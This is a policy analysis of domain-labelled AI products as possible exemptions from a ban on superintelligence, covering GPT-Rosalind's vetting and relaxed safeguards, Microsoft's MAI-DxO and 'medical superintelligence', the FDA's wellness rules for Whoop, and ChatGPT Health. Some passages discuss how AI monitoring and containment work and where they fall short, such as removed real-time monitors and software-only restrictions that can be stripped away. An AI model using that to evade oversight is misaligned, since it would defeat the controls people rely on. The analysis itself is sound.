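OpenAI sells GPT-Rosalind together with a Life Sciences Research plugin, which connects a model to more than 50 scientific databases and tools and gives it ready-made procedures for tasks such as searching for similar DNA sequences. OpenAI made the plugin free at launch and says all users can run it with the company's "mainline models" instead of GPT-Rosalind. In June it added a second plugin, for checking and analysing sequencing data, on the same terms.

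Some of what OpenAI presents as special about GPT-Rosalind is available without it. OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* lists deeper biological reasoning, procedures for reviewing literature, longer reasoning on complex tasks, and access to scientific tools as differences from general-purpose models. Only the first clearly depends on biology training. A researcher can add the tools and procedures to a general-purpose model, and GPT-5.5 Pro already reasons for longer.

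OpenAI now calls Rosalind its "life sciences brand", which also includes Rosalind Workbench, a research workspace with viewers for proteins and DNA sequences. People can use the workspace without access to the GPT-Rosalind model. An official who went by the name would therefore treat two laboratories alike even if one used the restricted biology model and the other used Workbench with the same general model that a law firm uses.

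### How organisations get access

Most companies use a domain label to attract customers, but OpenAI also uses GPT-Rosalind's label to limit who can use the model. An organisation must be doing legitimate scientific research with a clear public benefit, have governance and safety controls that prevent misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure, well-managed environment.

An authorised member of the organisation applies, proves the organisation's identity and describes the research and intended use. OpenAI also runs business-verification and compliance checks on non-government applicants to catch fraudulent ones. If the application succeeds, an owner or administrator of the organisation's account must accept the terms before OpenAI turns the model on. The customer then decides which staff have a legitimate need for the model and must remove access for those who no longer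 do. It may use GPT-Rosalind for internal work but may not build it into a product for outsiders. Such a product could let one approved company supply the model to many unapproved ones.

After approving a customer, OpenAI keeps checking for signs of weapons work, hacking or use that is "materially inconsistent with the customer's approved purpose", and it can narrow or revoke access. This makes the stated purpose a condition of access, not just marketing. A customer who said "cancer research" and then spent months on something else would risk losing the model if OpenAI noticed. However, OpenAI does not describe any technical barrier that would stop a customer from using GPT-Rosalind for work outside biology, such as writing accounting software.

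OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April for business customers in the United States and quickly widened access. In May it admitted government and allied partners with approved missions in public health and biodefence, such as planning for disease outbreaks. In June it admitted eligible organisations worldwide and offered a managed workspace to those without an enterprise account. In October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* added sponsored access for university laboratories, though the help page limits this to laboratories in the United States. Each extension brought in people with a good reason to use the model, and nothing suggests that OpenAI dropped its conditions to admit them. But OpenAI alone decides who counts as a legitimate researcher, it earns money from most approvals, and neither its launch announcement nor its help page gives the share of applicants it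 refuses.

### Looser safeguards for approved users

Approved customers get looser safeguards than the public. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to answer advanced biology questions that GPT-5.5 may refuse. It also left out the automated monitors that can block an unsafe answer to an ordinary user in real time. It relies instead on vetting, contracts and reviews of suspicious activity, which mostly work after the model has answered.

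OpenAI relaxed the rules only for the field in which the customer has shown a need. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 keeps all of GPT-5.5's restrictions on hacking, and it still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon.

Under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to rate dangerous abilities, OpenAI treats GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as High for biological and chemical risk, one level below Critical. GPT-5.5 has the same rating, as do all three general models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI judged all of these models capable enough to need special precautions, but chose different precautions for the public and for approved scientists.

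OpenAI's own rules restrict advanced biology by default, but exempt people with an approved scientific purpose from much of the restriction. By November 2026 OpenAI had divided this exemption into two tiers. The Discovery tier covers everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and comes with stricter monitoring. The Research tier covers frontier biology and includes the GPT-6 version. Discovery customers must pass a further review to move to the Research tier.

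This is a fairly careful exemption, because OpenAI can check who the customer is, see at least some of what they do with the model, and switch it off. A legislature that exempted scientific AI would need an authority with similar powers, or it would have to rely on what developers and users say about themselves. Any research exemption faces this difficulty, including the one in the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's system also has the advantage of a clear aim, which is to keep dangerous biology away from people who might misuse it, and a customer's identity and purpose are relevant to that.

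Neither does much to restrict general capability. OpenAI's reviewers check whether an applicant is a genuine research organisation, and an applicant that passes receives a model about as capable as GPT-5.5 outside the life sciences. This hardly matters at present, because anyone can use GPT-5.5 for other work and so has no reason to go through a biosecurity review for it. If powerful general AI were prohibited with an exemption for science, the ordinary model would be illegal and its biology version would be the lawful way to get the same general abilities. Drug companies would then have a reason to use it for much more than drug research, and OpenAI would have a reason to approve more of them.

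### The Genesis Mission

Governments want general models for science too. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that uses AI to speed up American research in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. The order calls for scientific models specific to each field, but also for AI agents that can explore designs and automate research. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose main products are general models. OpenAI was already working with national laboratories, and its partnership with Los Alamos now includes designing proteins and catalysts. The mission's range of subjects favours general models, since a laboratory that studies both fusion and proteins can use one model for both. The mission also gives the US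 government an interest in how lawmakers would word a scientific exemption. If government laboratories come to depend on general models, an exemption that covered only narrow ones would shut down public research programmes, and the Department of Energy would probably join the companies in asking for a wider one.

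## Microsoft's "medical superintelligence"

A few months before Anthropic launched Claude for Life Sciences, Microsoft applied the label "medical" to superintelligence. King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of very difficult medical cases, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, later cited the result to argue that AI can be superhuman in one field without the dangers of a superhuman general system. If Suleyman is right, a ban on superintelligence could safely exempt medical superintelligence.

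### How MAI-DxO works

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, software that directs a language model through the steps of a task. Microsoft did not train a model for MAI-DxO, which instructs an existing general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's o3, to play a panel of five doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani et al., 2025) describes the roles. "Dr. Hypothesis" keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and updates it after each finding. "Dr. Test-Chooser" picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them, and "Dr. Challenger" argues against the leading diagnosis. "Dr. Stewardship" objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and "Dr. Checklist" looks for invalid test names and inconsistent reasoning. After a debate, the panel asks the patient questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

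One case involved a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, o3 fixed on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, the same model considered poisons inside the hospital from the first round and asked the patient about hand sanitiser. The patient admitted drinking it, a test for toxic alcohols confirmed this, and the total cost was $795.

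The researchers tested the panel separately on models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Microsoft contributed the instructions and the surrounding software, so MAI-DxO is a sophisticated example of the lightest kind of domain product.

### The benchmark

The *New England Journal of Medicine* regularly publishes detailed accounts of puzzling cases. Nori and colleagues turned 304 consecutive cases from 2017 to 2025 into interactive exercises. The doctor or AI system being tested reads two or three sentences about a patient and has to ask for everything else. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and releases a finding only in response to a specific request. If the original article never mentioned a test, the Gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because replying "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Physicians reviewed 508 of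 the Gatekeeper's answers, flagged eight as potentially problematic and found none that revealed the diagnosis.

Another model, the Judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, meaning the patient's treatment would be largely the same. When Microsoft's own physicians regraded 112 diagnoses, they disagreed with the Judge on five. The benchmark also adds up the cost of each work-up, charging $300 per visit plus the price of each test ordered, based on a large US health system's price list.

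For comparison, Microsoft recruited 21 physicians from the US and the UK with a median of 12 years' experience.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

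The physicians attempted only the 56 newest cases, while the models' scores cover all 304. This difference probably doesn't favour the models, which tended to do better on the newest cases. Most of those cases appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the high scores.

Microsoft's announcement combines two results that would each be impressive alone but came from different versions of MAI-DxO. It leads with the 85% score and adds that MAI-DxO reaches the right diagnosis at a lower cost than physicians. The version that scored 85.5% cost about 2.4 times as much as the physicians did, and the version that cost less than they did scored 79.9%.

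The physicians also worked under unusual limits. They could not use search engines, language models or other online sources, because the researchers feared they would find the published cases. King and Nori acknowledge that the physicians had no access to colleagues or textbooks either. All 21 were generalists, who in practice would refer many of these patients to a specialist. Because every case in the benchmark is a serious diagnostic puzzle, the benchmark cannot measure how often MAI-DxO would wrongly diagnose a healthy person with a disease.

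Microsoft relaxed one of these limits in a later evaluation, which *Science* published in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources, while MAI-DxO scored 83%. On a new set of more typical emergency cases, physicians scored 47% and MAI-DxO 80%. The rules of the test and the choice of cases therefore explain quite a lot of the original four-to-one ratio. The remaining gap is very large, although Microsoft again compared its system with individual doctors, not specialist teams.

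### Where the diagnostic skill comes from

Most of MAI-DxO's lead over physicians came from OpenAI's general-purpose model, o3, rather than from what Microsoft added. In the 2025 results, the best version of MAI-DxO beat the average physician by about 66 percentage points. Plain o3, with a short prompt explaining how to ask questions and order tests, beat the average physician by about 59, roughly nine-tenths of that lead. The comparison is rough because the physicians and the models attempted different numbers of cases.

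The standard panel raised o3's accuracy by only 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Combining several panels gave a statistically significant gain of about seven points. With o3, the single panel's main benefit was a 40% cut in testing costs, which would matter to a hospital. The panel improved accuracy more in weaker models, and the average gain across models was 11 points.

Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that in the 2026 evaluation, performance again depended heavily on the underlying model and the orchestrator's gains were limited in emergency cases. A Ukrainian account by Сизов (2026), *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, attributes much of the improvement to stronger base models, with the best results coming from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex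 diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a separate study in *Science* found that o1, an older general model from OpenAI, consistently outperformed physicians on difficult diagnostic reasoning, including real emergency cases.

Nori and colleagues attribute the high scores to the models' breadth. Medicine is too large for one person to master, so doctors choose between wide and deep knowledge, while frontier models combine the two. This plausibly explains why the models do so well on cases that cross specialties, but it is an odd basis for the idea of a superintelligence that stays within a domain.

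### Suleyman's case for superintelligence in one domain

Suleyman set out that idea in November 2025, when Microsoft formed a superintelligence team under his leadership. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) notes that the launch followed Microsoft's renegotiated deal with OpenAI and that the team planned to build its own frontier models.

*Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond human performance at all tasks and can keep improving itself. Suleyman warns that every laboratory and government would have to continuously contain such systems and align them with human interests, and says he has met nobody with a reassuring account of how to do this. He argues that the benefits people want, such as better medicine and cheaper energy, lie in particular fields. Microsoft should therefore build "humanist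 superintelligence", meaning systems that work on specific problems, tend to focus on a single domain and have limited autonomy. He expects a series of such systems to pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges" than a general one, and offers MAI-DxO as a "directional example".

Suleyman made the point more firmly in his Project Syndicate article *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), writing that "we must focus on domain-specific superintelligence".

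Some of this argument is persuasive. AlphaFold predicts protein structures better than any human and nobody worries about containing it, so superhuman ability in one domain is clearly possible. An AI system with a fixed job and few powers is also easier to supervise than one that sets its own goals. But MAI-DxO is weak evidence for the argument because it is built quite differently from AlphaFold.

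The essay also misstates the evidence. It says that human doctors "max out at about 20%" on the journal's cases, but 20% was the physicians' average, and the best of them reached 41%. It adds that doctors need many more expensive tests than the system that scored 85%, but that version's tests and visits cost more than twice as much as the doctors'. Even the best physician scored about half as well as MAI-DxO, so these errors don't change the ranking, but they make the case for a medical *super*intelligence look stronger than it is. The label also goes further than Suleyman's own forecast of "expert level performance" across diagnostics, together with strong planning and prediction in clinics.

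The essay's three domains, medicine, clean energy and personal AI companions, vary greatly in breadth. Suleyman's version of clean energy includes new materials, batteries, power grids, carbon removal and fusion. An AI system that produced breakthroughs in all of these would be close to a general scientific researcher, so calling it "scientific superintelligence" would narrow its scope very little. The companion is meant to help people learn, get things done and feel supported, which covers nearly anything a person might ask of an assistant. If a companion counts as domain-specific, "humanist" describes the company's intentions more than any limit on the system's abilities.

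### A domain in the task and not in the model

MAI-DxO is medical because Microsoft gave it medical cases, medical instructions and a list of medical tests. The underlying model, o3, is general-purpose, and the five roles aren't especially medical either. A mechanic looking for an engine fault could also use people to rank the possible causes, choose the next test, question the reasoning and watch the budget.

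An exemption based on stated purpose would cover MAI-DxO, as it would the hypothetical oncology assistant. A capability rule is harder to apply because officials could test either the finished system, which can only ask questions, order tests and diagnose, or the model inside it. A compute threshold would apply only to that model, which another company supplied.

This arrangement is fairly harmless while the general model is below the level of superintelligence. Nori and colleagues present the freedom to swap models as an advantage for hospitals, which would not depend on any single supplier. But with the same freedom, a routine upgrade could put a general superintelligence inside a "medical superintelligence" without changing the product's visible function.

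### What a medical-only system would look like

Systems built specifically for medical diagnosis have existed for decades. Nori and colleagues cite programs from the 1960s onwards that calculated how likely each disease was from the findings so far and chose the next test accordingly. Researchers built them for kidney disease, pathology and trauma care, and Eric Horvitz, who co-wrote the MAI-DxO paper, worked on several. These programs could not do unrelated tasks such as writing letters or software. They never spread widely, largely because experts had to supply the probabilities linking each finding to each disease, which was slow and laborious.

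A modern version could learn those links from millions of patient records. It might take structured inputs such as laboratory results, scans and coded symptoms, and return a ranked list of diseases with a suggested test. Like AlphaFold, and unlike MAI-DxO, it would be unable to write software or do legal work even if someone removed its instructions and safeguards.

A system with only clinical knowledge would probably do worse on exactly the cases Microsoft chose. Patients describe their problems in ordinary language, and the cause may lie in their job, their travels or something they drank. Solving the hand-sanitiser case required knowledge of what sanitiser contains, where a hospital patient would find it and why someone withdrawing from alcohol might want it. A system without that knowledge might miss the connection unless a doctor thought to enter it. Perhaps developers could train a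 model with enough everyday knowledge to take a patient's history but not enough to do much else. MAI-DxO provides no evidence on whether that is possible, because Microsoft didn't attempt it.

### Microsoft's best reply

Microsoft could reply that a system's danger depends on what it can do in the world as well as what its model knows. MAI-DxO has three permitted actions. It cannot send money, run programs or pursue a project of its own, and a doctor can ignore its diagnosis. Suleyman calls in his essay for "real restrictions on autonomy" as well as specialisation. In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025), the company promises to put human control ahead of maximum capability. On this view, whether or not anyone calls it narrow, a general model inside a tightly limited medical system is safer than the same model acting autonomously.

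This is a good reply for a hospital, where most of the risk from a diagnostic tool comes from wrong diagnoses and unnecessary tests, and limits on the tool's actions help with both. It is a much weaker reason to exempt the system from a ban on superintelligence. Someone has to train the general model before anyone can confine it to medicine, and Suleyman's own warning about containment applies as soon as the model is trained. The restrictions are also part of the software around the model, so anyone who has the model can run it without them. A lawmaker who accepted the reply would need to regulate access to the underlying model and the actions it can take, and calling the system "medical" would do little to accomplish either.

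### Microsoft's work since 2025

King and Nori described MAI-DxO as a research demonstration, not approved for clinical use. Its next step is a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians working independently. Lapid (2026) reports in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* that the team will test whether the system can triage patients in the emergency waiting room. EconoTimes says Microsoft gave no start date.

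Microsoft is also developing a healthcare model with Mayo Clinic, the American hospital group, as Euronews' *Microsoft and Mayo Clinic develop new ‘safe and trusted’ AI for health* (2026) reported in June. Mayo Clinic contrasts the model with general-purpose AI, calls it "purpose-built for healthcare" and plans to use it first in its own clinics. The model could be a better example of Suleyman's idea than MAI-DxO. But the phrase "purpose-built" doesn't rule out a general-purpose model underneath, since OpenAI also used it for GPT-Rosalind, whose second version was made from GPT-5.5.

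Microsoft still uses the label. It published *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) on the day the *Science* paper appeared. The models Microsoft AI promotes on the same website are for reasoning, programming, speech, transcription and images. It advertises the reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, partly by citing its results on a software engineering test.

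## Whoop and the widening of the US wellness exemption

Whoop, a Boston company, sells a screenless fitness band by subscription. In May 2025 it introduced Blood Pressure Insights, which estimates the wearer's blood pressure each morning. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, told Whoop in July that the feature was an unauthorised medical device. In January 2026 the FDA revised its policy to let wearables estimate blood pressure without its approval, and in June it closed the case.

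The legal test applied to Whoop's band also decides whether ChatGPT Health is a medical device, although the band is clearly not a general-purpose model. According to SGB Media, Whoop trained the feature on more than 32,000 sleep sessions to turn heart rate and blood-flow patterns into two numbers, and it does nothing else. The dispute is also a complete example of category drift, going from a new product function to a wider exemption in about a year.

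### The intended-use test

Federal law defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The definition depends on intended use because the same object can be medical or not. For example, a blood-oxygen monitor for hospitals needs FDA clearance, while the agency has separate categories for monitors sold to athletes and pilots.

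Officials can look beyond a company's own description of a product when deciding its intended use. The governing regulation, 21 CFR 801.4 (eCFR, *Meaning of intended uses*, 2021), refers to the company's "objective intent", which officials may infer from its statements, the product's design or composition, or the circumstances in which the product is sold. They may also consider whether the company knows that customers use the product for a purpose it never advertised. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer Products* (2021) says that the FDA added the words about design in 2021, and lists other possible evidence, such as instructions to sales staff and internal documents.

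However, The National Law Review reports that courts have, with very few exceptions, determined intended use from the claims a manufacturer makes to promote its product. So a disclaimer does not settle a product's intended use in principle, but in practice a company that words its claims carefully has a good chance of having its stated use accepted.

### The general wellness policy

The definition of a device, read broadly, could cover many harmless products, such as an app that plays relaxing music. Congress dealt with part of this problem in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which excludes from the definition software intended to encourage a healthy lifestyle if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA goes further and does not intend to examine low-risk general wellness products, even if they are legally devices.

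The second arrangement is enforcement discretion, which the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) distinguishes from the statutory exclusion. Unlike software that Congress excluded, a product under enforcement discretion may well be a device, but the FDA has chosen not to enforce device requirements against it. The agency sets out that choice in guidance, which binds neither the agency nor companies and which it can rewrite without Congress.

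When Whoop launched its feature, the 2019 version of the FDA's *General Wellness* was in force. To qualify for the exemption, a product had to be low risk and intended only for general wellness. Wellness uses included fitness, sleep and stress management, as well as encouraging habits that are widely accepted to help with a chronic disease, such as exercise to reduce the risk of high blood pressure. A product was not low risk if it pierced the skin, was an implant, or used a technology that needs specific controls, such as a laser. The FDA also advised companies to check whether it already regulated products of the same type, which it did for blood-pressure monitors.

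### The warning letter

FDA officials met Whoop twice in May 2025, and in June the company wrote to them to argue that its blood-pressure feature was not a device. The agency rejected this in a warning letter dated 14 July, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2025). Its main argument was that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so a product designed to do it is intended for diagnosis, whatever the company says. As precedent, the FDA cited blood-pressure monitors that it had regulated as devices even though their labels did not mention diagnosing high blood pressure.

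The FDA also cited Whoop's marketing and app design against the company. Whoop's website listed the feature as an example of "medical-grade health & performance insights", and the app displayed readings on a green, yellow and orange gauge that indicated a target range. The agency thought Whoop's disclaimers did not outweigh this, and it had evidence that some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

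Finally, the FDA argued that the feature was not low risk. If the band gives a falsely low reading to someone with hypertension and a doctor then measures a high value, the doctor and patient may both blame nerves at the clinic and leave the condition untreated. Hypertension often has no symptoms, so the patient may have no other warning before a stroke or heart attack.

The agency threatened seizure, an injunction and fines. On 16 September, the FDA's *Do Not Use Unauthorized Devices for Measuring Blood Pressure* (2025) extended the agency's position to the whole market, telling the public to avoid unauthorised blood-pressure features on any smartwatch or ring. It said such products were outside the wellness policy because they were "not low risk".

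### Whoop's defence

Whoop's chief executive, Will Ahmed, argued that wearables had long displayed heart rate and breathing trends without FDA clearance, and that "blood pressure is no different". Athletech News' *FDA Warns Whoop on Blood Pressure* also quotes him complaining that the agency had declined to review all the details of the feature. In August the company said it would not disable the tool, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025).

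The comparison with heart rate is good, but Whoop's marketing undercut it. The feature came with a band called the Whoop MG, which Bloomberg Law notes is short for "medical grade". *WHOOP, There It Is* (Karow, 2026) points out that Whoop bundled blood pressure with its FDA-cleared medical features in its most expensive subscription, separate from ordinary health monitoring. Whoop was marketing the feature to customers as medical while telling the regulator it was for wellness. AI developers could have the opposite incentive under a law that exempts medicine, since a medical label would help them with both customers and regulators.

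### The January 2026 guidance

The FDA published revised wellness guidance on 6 January 2026, sixteen weeks after telling the public not to use these products. It did not ask for public comment first, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. The statute and the regulation on intended use did not change.

| | 2019 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
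|---|---|---|
| Role of blood pressure | A condition that healthy habits may help with | Also a value that a wearable may estimate for wellness |
| Closest example | A portable pulse monitor for exercise and hiking | A wrist-worn product that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure |
| Rules for sensors | None specific to them | Six conditions |
| Telling users to see a doctor | Not covered | Permitted, with limits on the wording |
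| FDA's view of a wearable that estimates blood pressure | A device, and not low risk (in the 2025 letter) | A low-risk wellness product, if the conditions hold |

The slides from a February briefing, the FDA's *Refresh on General Wellness* (2026), set out the conditions. A product that senses blood pressure or similar values from outside the body can qualify if its outputs are solely for wellness and it:

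- does not pierce the skin and is not an implant;
- does not use technology that may be unsafe without specific controls;
- is not intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease;
- is not intended to replace an FDA-authorised device;
- does not prompt or guide specific clinical action;
- does not show values that mimic clinical ones, unless someone has validated them.

Companies also may not describe such a product as medical or clinical grade. The restrictions cover the product's design as well as its advertising, so an app that displayed a diagnostic threshold would not qualify for the exemption even if its marketing followed the rules.

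A product may alert users that seeing a health professional could be helpful, but the alert must not name a disease, give a clinical threshold, recommend treatment, or use words, colours or sounds that mark the reading as abnormal. It also must not be part of continuing monitoring to manage a disease. The FDA explained at the briefing that the alert can still go off at a clinical threshold. For example, the usual threshold for tachycardia, an abnormally fast heartbeat, is a resting heart rate of 100 beats per minute. An app may alert the user at exactly that rate if it mentions neither the number nor the condition. It can say that the user's heart rate has been high and suggest checking with a doctor if this is unexpected.

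This limits what the company may tell users much more than what the product may detect. Gonzalez and Newberger expect it to confuse people, who will learn that they should see a doctor but not why. They also find the text inconsistent, because it allows validated clinical values in one place and rules out clinical thresholds in another.

The validation condition could have been the main safeguard against the false reassurance that worried the FDA in July, but officials at the briefing said it has no specific requirements. A manufacturer may run its own tests, and the FDA "may request" a summary if the results are not public. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* notes that inclusion under the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

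### Decision-support software for doctors

On the same day, the FDA revised a second guidance, on software that helps health professionals make decisions. The Cures Act excludes this software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors. It must work with medical information and support a professional's decision about a patient's care. It must also explain the basis of its recommendations well enough that the professional does not have to rely primarily on them.

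Gonzalez and Newberger consider the changes to the third criterion the most significant. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific answer instead of a list of options was a device. The FDA still thinks such software fails the criterion, but it now intends not to enforce the rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It takes the same approach to some risk scores. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid review, but not if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. Under the fourth criterion, developers can now give a more general summary of how their software works.

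The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, promoted both documents as a way to cut regulation and encourage innovation in AI, although neither specifically mentions AI. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental shift toward deregulation in the second, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls its changes incremental. The exclusion covers only software for professionals. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), existing device policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers. A general-purpose model could therefore fall under different rules depending on whether it suggests a diagnosis to a doctor or to a patient.

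### How the dispute ended

The FDA closed the case on 17 June 2026 with a two-paragraph letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026). It said it would not enforce the device rules because Whoop had changed the feature and its labelling, and because the guidance had been updated. The decision covers only the feature "as modified", so a later change could reopen the question.

The letter does not list the modifications. When Karow checked in January, Whoop seemed to have changed little except to stop describing the blood-pressure feature as medical or clinical grade. It may have made more changes by June, perhaps to the coloured gauge.

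Whoop's changes alone could not have resolved the dispute as the FDA had framed it. In July 2025 the agency's position was that estimating blood pressure made the product a device, so Whoop could have complied only by getting authorisation or removing the feature. New wording became a sufficient remedy, or part of one, only after the guidance changed. In August 2026 Whoop was still selling blood-pressure estimates alongside heart screening in a $359-a-year membership, according to Washenko (2026), in *Why would you pay $359 for the most expensive Whoop membership?*

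### Did company pressure change the policy?

Whoop defied the FDA, which then rewrote its policy in a way that made Whoop's product acceptable. The new policy's example of a wrist-worn product that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure closely matches Whoop's band. However, the evidence that Whoop caused the change is incomplete.

Whoop did put pressure on the FDA. Axios reports that the company told the agency that regulating the feature ran counter to the deregulatory policy of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, whose department includes the FDA. *Breaking News* (2025), a July newsletter item, mentions that Ahmed had recently met Kennedy and that another Whoop executive had testified to a House committee. Karow describes an attempt to bypass the FDA by lobbying Kennedy, which she had not expected to work.

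The smart-ring maker Oura also wanted the rules changed, and in December 2025 its chief executive, Tom Hale, called in *The Wall Street Journal* for a new category of "digital health screeners". As Oura describes the proposal, these products could screen for conditions such as high blood pressure without the full process for a diagnostic tool, but would have to meet accuracy standards. A month later the FDA instead kept screening out of the wellness category and admitted blood-pressure estimates without a fixed accuracy standard.

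Whoop's lobbying disclosures give no sign that it lobbied on the guidance. Congress.wiki, which compiles such filings, shows that Whoop spent about $140,000 lobbying Congress on appropriations, the defence budget and privacy. This is only weak evidence against a campaign to influence the guidance, because the filings might not include conversations between a chief executive and a cabinet secretary.

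The administration also had its own reasons for widening the exemption. Kennedy told a House committee in June 2025, before the warning letter, that he wanted all Americans to use wearables, and Fortune (2025) reported that he was planning a major advertising campaign on preventive health. The guidance for doctors' software also suggests a wider programme, since it was unrelated to Whoop and revised a version that, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, Senator Bill Cassidy had criticised in 2024.

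The FDA probably wrote the new text because the administration already favoured wearables and Whoop's refusal to back down made blood pressure an urgent case. None of these sources shows that Ahmed's meeting or the company's arguments led to the change. A consultation on a draft would have put companies' requests and the FDA's answers on the record, but the agency did not hold one.

### Correction or expansion

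Some specialists thought the FDA was wrong in July 2025, so on their view the January guidance corrected a mistake. Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025), in *Blood Pressure Rising*, argue that the agency had always judged products by their makers' claims, and that the "inherent association" standard would cover products it had tolerated for years. For example, a low blood-oxygen reading is associated with lung disease, and an abnormal heart rate with heart disease. Karow adds that bathroom scales would become medical devices because weight is associated with obesity.

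This objection is convincing against the FDA's main argument but less so on risk. The agency had explained in detail how a wrong blood-pressure reading could hurt someone, and officials at the February briefing cited no new data on the accuracy of wearables. The FDA could have dropped the idea of inherent association and still required independent evidence that the readings were accurate. Aktiia had already obtained FDA clearance for a cuffless blood-pressure monitor, and Apple for a feature that notifies users of possible hypertension.

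The FDA presents the change as a clarification that leaves the policy's "basic tenets" intact. This is fair for most of the guidance, since the two main requirements are the same and a company still needs authorisation to tell users they may have hypertension. The Congressional Research Service similarly describes the policy's scope as somewhat expanded. On blood pressure, though, the FDA changed its position. It had called these wearables "not low risk" in September, and in January it described one as a low-risk wellness product. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) also states that the new policy departs from the earlier position.

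So the exemption did expand to cover a product already on sale, even if the FDA's original objection was partly mistaken. All three routes of category drift played a part. Wearables moved from counting steps towards clinical measurements, Whoop kept selling while the FDA threatened enforcement, and the agency then widened the text. The FDA could do this alone because the exemption rests largely on its own discretion. The drafters of a medical exemption to a superintelligence ban could prevent a similar change by requiring a vote of the legislature to widen it, though honest mistakes would then take longer to fix.

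Makary told Fox Business that companies whose device or software is "simply providing information" can do so without FDA regulation. That description could cover nearly everything a chatbot does, but the guidance itself is much narrower. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA did not specifically address AI products in the update, and that questions remain about how the wellness policy applies to generative AI.

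## ChatGPT Health and the US definition of a medical device

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, the day after the FDA published its revised wellness guidance. The product reads users' medical records and explains their test results, and its name attracts people with questions about their health. But OpenAI says it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", which helps keep it outside device law because those are two of the purposes that make a product a medical device in the US. Whoop tried much the same approach with its blood pressure feature, but that feature produced only two numbers. ChatGPT Health answers whatever a user types, so its intended use is much harder to determine.

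### What OpenAI launched

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a separate space inside ChatGPT. Users in the United States can connect their medical records through b.well, a company with links to American healthcare providers. They can also connect Apple Health and apps such as MyFitnessPal, then ask how their cholesterol is changing, what to raise with a doctor, or which insurance plan suits the care they use. Some of the apps have little to do with medicine, such as AllTrails, which suggests hikes, and Instacart, which turns a meal plan into a shopping list.

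Most of what OpenAI added concerns data and privacy. Health chats have their own memory, which other chats cannot read, and OpenAI does not train its foundation models on them. As with Claude for Healthcare, the additions are connectors and settings around a general-purpose model. OpenAI says that more than 260 physicians gave feedback on model outputs over 600,000 times and that this feedback went into "the model that powers Health". OpenAI does not describe a separate medical model, and Goldman reported at the launch that the product shares its core models with the rest of ChatGPT. A commentator quoted by Medical Brief complains that outsiders do not know how ChatGPT Health was trained.

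According to OpenAI, over 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. That figure comes from the company's analysis of ordinary ChatGPT conversations before ChatGPT Health existed, and it includes questions about both diet and chest pain. It shows that people were already using a general chatbot for health advice when it had no health label.

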